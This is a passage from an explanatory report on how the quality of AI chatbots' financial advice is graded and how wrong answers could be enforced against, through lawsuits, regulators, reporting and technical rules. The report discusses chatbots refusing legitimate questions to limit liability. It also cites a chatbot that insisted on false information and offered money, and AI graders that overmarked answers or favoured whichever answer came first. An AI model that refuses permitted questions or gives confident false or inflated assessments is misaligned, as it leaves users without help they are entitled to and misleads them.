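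Agreement on the quality of personalised advice has been similar, though the evidence is thinner. For *Fund2Persona* (2026), 15 people with finance or investment experience each compared ten pairs of answers. They chose the same answer as the AI graders 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.57. Ross and Lo had two AI graders compare explanations of investment advice. Kappa between the graders averaged 0.44 to 0.58, depending on which model had written the explanations, but two AI graders can agree because they share a mistake.

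A test on a Polish legal exam went much worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave every script a higher mark than the human examiners did, even though it had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave 90 points to a script by Claude and 85 to one by Bielik, a Polish model, although the examiners thought Bielik's work was much worse. It also missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses the examiners noticed. GPT-4o is an old model and marked only a few scripts, but a confident, well-organised answer about pension tax could mislead an AI grader in the same way.

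An AI grader may also have learned the same folklore and outdated rules as the chatbot it is marking. For example, it may approve an answer that gives the old £85,000 limit for British deposit protection. Testers should therefore give it the current rule and its start date along with the question. They can check the grader by including answers with known errors and counting how many it catches. If it compares two answers, they should show it the pair in both orders. When Hallak and colleagues did this with Llama-8B, a small model, it chose the answer shown first both times in about a quarter of comparisons.

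Simpler automatic measures can't replace human graders either. Ahmed and colleagues compared experts' marks for definitions with software scores for readability and for closeness in meaning to a reference. Neither score predicted the experts' overall marks. Some good definitions scored low because they differed from the reference, and the experts gave high marks to some that were harder to read than the originals.

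*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends calibrating AI graders against answers that people have already rated, and having experts check the results regularly. When graders strongly disagree, an expert should review the answer, because averaging the scores would hide the problem. If one grader gives an answer 5 out of 5 and another gives it 1, the average of 3 makes the answer look mediocre, when it may contain a serious error that only one grader detected.

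Even perfect marking of answers can't show whether people understand them and make good choices. Ahmed and colleagues asked participants to choose a savings account for a fictional saver. Those who got all their guidance from a simulated chatbot were less likely to choose the right account than those who read a web page of questions and answers. The chatbot could answer only three preset questions, so real chatbots may do better. Yet participants who had seen it were more likely to say they would use a chatbot for financial decisions in future, which makes user satisfaction a poor measure of quality.

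### Who should write the answer key?

The source of the answer key should depend on the kind of question. For allowances, benefits and deposit protection, testers can use the government department or public body responsible for the rule. Calculations also need an independent check. In *TaxCalcBench*, human experts created the tax returns, and a conventional tax program, which always gives the same result for the same inputs, verified the answers.

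Disputed questions need a panel that includes economists, financial planners and debt advisers. A debt adviser may know better than an economist how often people give up on a repayment plan. Two members could each write an answer key separately and settle their differences before anyone sees a chatbot's answer. Otherwise they might adjust the key to suit an answer they found persuasive.

Human experts are an imperfect standard. The graders at Money, who had long experience in financial journalism, sometimes differed by two full letter grades on the same answer. Specific criteria help because graders are more likely to agree on whether an answer gives the £3,000 allowance than on whether it deserves a B.

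Most organisations that have written answer keys have an interest in the results. OpenAI benefits if ChatGPT scores well. Saturn sells software to financial advisers, who may benefit if people distrust general-purpose chatbots. Which? sells its own money guidance for £49 a year. These interests don't make their marking wrong, but outsiders should be able to check it. Testers could publish the answers to some questions with their official sources, let an independent auditor inspect the rest, and correct the scores whenever someone proves an answer wrong.

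## How could accurate answers be enforced?

A customer who loses money because a British bank's AI assistant gave a wrong answer can complain to the bank, and then to an ombudsman who can order compensation. A ChatGPT user who acts on the same wrong answer would probably have to sue. No court appears to have awarded money to a user of a general-purpose chatbot over bad financial information.

### A £720 mistake

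Suppose a higher-rate taxpayer in the UK owns shares that have gained £12,300. In March she asks a chatbot how to use her £12,300 capital gains allowance. The chatbot accepts the figure and tells her to sell all the shares before the tax year ends on 5 April. The allowance is £3,000, so if she follows this advice she owes 24% tax on the remaining £9,300, which is £2,232.

Her loss from the wrong answer is £720, which is less than her tax bill because correct advice would have saved her only part of the tax. If the chatbot had corrected her, she could have sold half the shares in March and half after 5 April. Assuming the same share price, allowance and tax rate, she would have used two years' allowances and paid £1,512 in tax.

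The table lists eight ways of making such mistakes less common or compensating for them.

| Instrument | Who acts | What they must prove | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Developer or bank | Nothing | None |
| Provider's usage rules | Provider | A customer broke the rules | Loss of access |
| Consumer-protection law | Regulator or, in some countries, a consumer association | A false statement was likely to affect consumers' decisions | Order to stop, fines |
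| Licensing | Financial regulator | The company was in the business of giving regulated advice without permission | Prosecution, order to stop or repay |
| Duties on financial firms | Regulator, or an ombudsman for one customer's complaint | The firm broke its duties or treated the customer unfairly | Fines, compensation |
| Private lawsuit | User | Usually carelessness, reasonable reliance and a loss | Compensation |
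| Testing by a regulator posing as a customer | Regulator | Answers fell below a set standard | Bad publicity, or an investigation if the regulator has authority over the company |
| Failure reporting | Developer or bank | The failure was serious enough to report | Penalty for not reporting, if the law requires it |

### Do disclaimers change what people do?

Chatbots commonly display a warning that they can make mistakes. Such a warning would have been little help to the investor, who supplied the £12,300 figure herself and had no reason to check it.

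General warnings may make people more cautious without improving their judgement. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had 400 people answer logic questions and estimate numbers from images, then see a language model's advice and answer again. A disclaimer and two other interventions reduced reliance on wrong advice, but generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the model.

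Expressing doubt about a particular answer seems to help more. In *“I'm Not Sure, But…”* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from an AI search engine. When the AI began answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. However, a model can only express doubt if it detects that it might be wrong, and one trained on thousands of pages giving the £12,300 allowance may not.

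Telling people about a commercial interest made no clear difference to their choices in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment or Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment.

Disclaimers may do more to protect developers in court. In May 2025 a judge in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The judge relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings that its output could be wrong. The person who saw the false statement had also quickly realised it was untrue.

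### Rules that providers write themselves

Developers set conditions for using their models. OpenAI's usage policies, updated in October 2025, ban tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Under Anthropic's September 2025 policy, businesses that use Claude to give consumers investment advice must have a qualified professional review the advice and must disclose that they use AI.

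These rules mainly restrict customers, and developers usually enforce them by suspending an account or cutting off a business's access. They wouldn't help the investor recover £720 from the developer. They may not cover a question about a tax allowance, since anyone in the UK can explain an allowance without a licence. A developer can also change its rules whenever it likes.

### Could the investor sue?

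The best-known case about a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. It also linked to a page on the airline's website with the correct rule, that customers couldn't apply after travelling.

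Moffatt had to prove five things: that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless, that it was reasonable to rely on the statement, and that doing so caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to think one part of the site was more accurate than another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

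The Civil Resolution Tribunal measured the damages by asking what position Moffatt would have been in without the false statement. By the same method, the investor's claim would be for £720, not her whole tax bill of £2,232. She would need a record of the answer, like the screenshot Moffatt had kept.

Other courts may follow *Moffatt* but don't have to. Air Canada also defended itself badly, relying on contract terms it didn't produce and giving the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. A better-prepared company might do better, especially if its chatbot had displayed a clear warning.

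If the investor had used her bank's assistant, her case would be fairly similar to Moffatt's, because both would be customers who asked a company's own chatbot for help. But Moffatt asked about the airline's own fares, whereas the investor asked about a tax allowance, which she could have checked on a government website. The bank could argue that she should have checked, particularly since she had introduced the wrong figure.

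#### A claim against a general-purpose chatbot

The closest ruling on a general-purpose chatbot went against the user. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) describes a case that the Hangzhou Internet Court decided in December 2025. A man named Liang asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it gave him false information about a campus that, according to Sixth Tone, didn't exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan.

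The court found that the chatbot's promise didn't bind the developer, and that Liang had to prove the developer was at fault. It decided that the developer had taken reasonable care, because the developer had shown prominent warnings and used the industry's normal methods for improving accuracy. Liang also hadn't shown actual harm.

The investor has a stronger claim on harm, since she can point to a £720 loss, and she might also have a stronger claim on warnings. CTILS explains that the court expected developers to warn users conspicuously, at appropriate points, when professional questions involve personal or property safety. A Chinese court might therefore expect more than a general notice on the welcome page before the chatbot tells someone to sell shares. But she would still have to show that the developer was careless, and one wrong answer isn't enough to prove that.

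English law would raise similar problems. The courts have recognised claims for careless statements since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* in 1963, in which an advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's reference for another company. The agency lost the case because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility". Consumers now have more protection against unfair disclaimers, but the investor would still need to persuade a court that the developer had taken responsibility for the accuracy of the model's answer, and few people would risk suing over £720.

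#### Should developers pay for every mistake?

Strict liability would make a developer pay for harmful errors even if it had been careful. This would remove the hardest part of the investor's case, but the developer might respond by making its chatbot refuse to answer. Suppose 1,000 people ask about the allowance and 20 get a wrong answer that costs them £720 each, or £14,400 in total. If the chatbot refused and 50 of the 1,000 relied on an outdated web page instead, they would lose £36,000 in total. The Hangzhou court rejected strict liability partly because it thought the burden would hold back innovation.

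Making developers strictly liable for wrong answers could lead them to refuse questions about which shares to sell. They would have little reason to refuse questions about tax allowances, which they can easily look up. Strict liability could therefore be limited to official figures, with a maximum payment for each user.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and doesn't require proof of fault. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It covers only harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, so it doesn't cover a purely financial loss like the investor's.

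In the US, free-speech law could also protect developers. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after using a reference book to decide which wild mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court ruled that the information in the book wasn't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. A developer could argue that a general statement about a tax allowance is like the information in that book.

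However, a chatbot composes its own answers, unlike the publisher, which hadn't written the book. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* describes a similar distinction under Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for content their users post. Courts apply that protection to companies that host other people's content, but not to those that help create it. According to the article, plaintiffs are also likely to argue that a chatbot is a defective product if it predictably produces harmful falsehoods. No such claim over ordinary financial information appears to have succeeded.

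### Court orders to stop a false answer

In some countries a consumer association can sue before anyone has lost money. A German association sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, over the chatbot on its website. In April 2025 the chatbot had said that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither had completed any specialist training. The company fixed the chatbot after a warning letter, but refused to sign an agreement to pay a penalty if the false claims reappeared.

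Aesthetify told the Higher Regional Court of Hamm that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its answers weren't the company's own conduct. The court disagreed in May 2026, in a judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a regional consumer association. The judges took the fact that the company had been able to reprogram the chatbot easily as evidence that it had enough control over it. They banned the false claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each future breach, and allowed the company to appeal. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes this case and *Moffatt* as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website.

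Another German ruling involved a product closer to general-purpose chatbots. Google's AI Overviews had wrongly linked two publishing companies to subscription scams, partly by confusing them with other businesses. On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held Google directly responsible because the overviews made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google argued that users know they should check AI answers. The judges answered that the overview gave no hint that it might be unreliable, and that it would be much less useful if people had to check every link. They temporarily banned most of the claims.

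Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome the ruling as the accountability that AI companies need. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, argues that the principle extends to any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public. German law may be moving in that direction. A Hamburg court also held Grok's operator responsible for the chatbot's false claim that an association received government funding, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026).

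The Munich and Hamburg cases protected organisations from false statements about themselves. A wrong answer about a tax allowance damages nobody's reputation, so an investor misled by one couldn't rely on the same right. The Munich order is also temporary, and Google plans to appeal, ASIS International reports.

The Hamm ruling would be more useful against a bank in Germany whose assistant misstated a tax allowance while promoting the bank's investment services. A consumer association could get an order to stop the false statement, although any fine would go to the state, not the customer. If the UK's Competition and Markets Authority acted against a general-purpose developer, the developer could argue that an isolated wrong answer about tax isn't the kind of commercial practice the law covers.

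### What changes if the chatbot belongs to a bank

Licensing wouldn't solve the investor's problem, because a wrong tax allowance would stay outside the UK's licensing rules even if regulators accepted Fatchett's argument.

A bank already has a licence and must follow the Consumer Duty. The investor would first complain to the bank, which normally has eight weeks to reply. If it refused to pay, she could go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, and the decision binds the bank if she accepts it.

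She would still need to show what the assistant told her and that she would have acted differently with the right figure. The ombudsman would also have to decide whether the tax answer was closely enough connected with the bank's financial services. That would be easy to decide if the assistant gave the answer while helping her sell investments held with the bank. If she had asked a tax question unrelated to any product, the bank could argue that the complaint was outside the ombudsman's remit.

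The bank couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming the company that supplied its AI model, although it could try to recover its costs from that company.

Banks have a reason to make their assistants cautious, because they may be liable for a mistaken answer but lose little by telling a customer to consult an accountant. Regulators would therefore need to check for unnecessary refusals as well as false statements. Otherwise, customers might go to a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

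### Regulators posing as customers

In 2012 the predecessor of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tested investment advice by sending people posing as customers to six banks and building societies. In 231 visits, advisers gave unsuitable advice 11% of the time and failed to collect enough information another 15% of the time. The FCA later fined Santander UK £12.4 million over problems uncovered through the exercise.

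Chatbots are cheaper to test. A regulator could write 300 realistic questions about allowances, benefits and deposit protection, then ask them every month from ordinary accounts. If a chatbot made no mistakes, the regulator could be about 95% confident that its error rate on questions like these was below 1%, because a chatbot with a 1% error rate would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time:

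0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The regulator should include the free versions and retest soon after each Budget, when old figures are most likely to cause trouble.

If a bank's assistant failed a test, the FCA could investigate and fine the bank. If the FCA had no powers over a general-purpose chatbot that failed, it could only publish the result or pass it to another regulator. Publicity might still work, since a developer that ignored a complaint about £720 might act if an official table showed that its chatbot gave the wrong allowance 15% of the time and a rival's did so 1% of the time. But testing doesn't help people who have already lost money, and a chatbot can pass while making mistakes on subjects the regulator didn't think to test.

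### Reporting serious failures

Developers and banks can often find an error before a regulator does. On 19 October 2026, Jessica Rusu of the FCA said major incident reports should cover significant AI failures and near misses, according to EconoTimes. In a near miss, a bank might discover that its assistant had given customers the £12,300 allowance and correct them before anyone sold shares.

Mills recommends a framework for incidents that affect several firms because they rely on the same AI. It could set out when to escalate a problem, who is responsible and how to communicate, and authorities would practise using it. It would suit a fault in a model that ten banks use, but it probably wouldn't cover one chatbot's mistake about an allowance, even if many people lost small amounts.

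A reporting rule for consumer advice would need a lower threshold. It could require a report whenever a chatbot misstated an official figure in the same way to at least 100 people. If 500 people each lost £720, the total would be £360,000, but perhaps none of them would think their own loss worth going to court over.

Chatbot companies could also send corrections to users who were given the wrong figure, much as carmakers recall faulty cars. A company that keeps its users' conversations could find these people by searching for the figure. If the investor got the correction before 5 April, she could delay selling some of her shares. The search would raise privacy concerns, but software could do it without staff reading the conversations.

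Voluntary reporting is likely to miss errors that embarrass the company. Public records have gaps too. The OECD's AI incident monitor included the Hamburg ruling on Grok, but a £720 tax mistake is unlikely to make the news. Mills proposes that the FCA use AI to analyse complaints across financial firms, which might reveal a fault that each bank has seen only a few times. ChatGPT users' complaints wouldn't appear in those records, because these users have no formal route to complain.

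### What technical measures could a rule require?

A rule could require chatbots to take tax allowances and similar figures from a table of official values. For the UK's capital gains allowance, the table would list each past and present figure with the dates it applied. When someone asked about the allowance, software would look up the figure for the relevant country and date and give it to the model. The software would also compare that figure with the one in the question. In the investor's case, the two wouldn't match, so the chatbot would have to begin with a correction.

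The answer should state the country and tax year, as in "For the UK tax year 2026–27, the allowance is £3,000, not £12,300." The user can then see if the chatbot has assumed the wrong country.

A model can combine true statements from reliable sources into a false answer. Aesthetify told the Hamm court that its chatbot had learned only from the company's web pages and FAQs, which contained no false claims about the two directors. The consumer association didn't accept that this was proved, but it is plausible. A second program should therefore compare each official figure in the finished answer with the table before the user sees it.

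Crude filters can block true statements along with false ones. Aesthetify tried to fix its chatbot by instructing it to answer neutrally when asked about specialists and by blocking the German word for a medical specialist. But according to the judgment, some doctors who worked or had worked for the company were specialists. The block also prevents the chatbot from telling patients about them. Similarly, a bank that blocked every answer containing "£12,300" would stop its assistant from explaining what the allowance used to be.

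Advertising rules could require a label on every paid recommendation and keep payments from affecting the answer. Because labels alone may do little, a regulator could also ban chatbots from arguing for a sponsor's product and require them to show the cheapest comparable product they can find.

Companies should also keep a record of the answer, its sources and the version of the model. This would help the investor prove what the chatbot told her, and would show whether the developer knew about the fault. Bloomberg Government reports that one US federal court has already ordered an AI company to preserve user logs. But users should still be able to delete their conversations, even if this makes a later claim harder to prove.

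These rules could go wrong if regulators treated disputed opinions as facts. Suppose a regulator declared that everyone should save 10–15% of their income at every age. A chatbot that told a young doctor to save less until her pay rose could break the rule, even though many economists would support the advice. A regulator can avoid this by enforcing accuracy only where there is an official figure or a plainly false claim. On disputed questions, it could require chatbots to mention serious disagreement without telling them which side to take.

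### A free public service

Enforcement may make commercial chatbots more accurate, but it can't make the best ones affordable. Mills therefore recommends that the FCA consider bringing together organisations to develop a free AI service for financial information, guidance and support. It would draw on trusted sources and direct people to services such as debt advice, pensions guidance and help with complaints or fraud.

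Mills suggests providing the service through a partnership with the government, consumer groups, financial firms and the Money and Pensions Service, a public body that already offers free guidance and might be well placed to run the service instead of the FCA. The partners could put existing services behind a single interface, hire an outside company to build a new one, or let the industry run it under public-interest governance.

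The investor could have used such a service to check her allowance before selling. Commercial chatbots could send people there instead of refusing a question and leaving them to search. The service would have no reason to favour a bank that paid commission, although the partners would need to prevent conflicts of interest if financial firms helped to fund or run it.

The proposal is at an early stage, and Mills leaves the partners to settle the funding and choose an operator. People may also keep using ChatGPT because it can help with other tasks. If they do, the public service's information would reach more of them if other chatbots could use it. The service would also make mistakes, so its operator would need to decide who compensates someone who loses £720 by following its advice.
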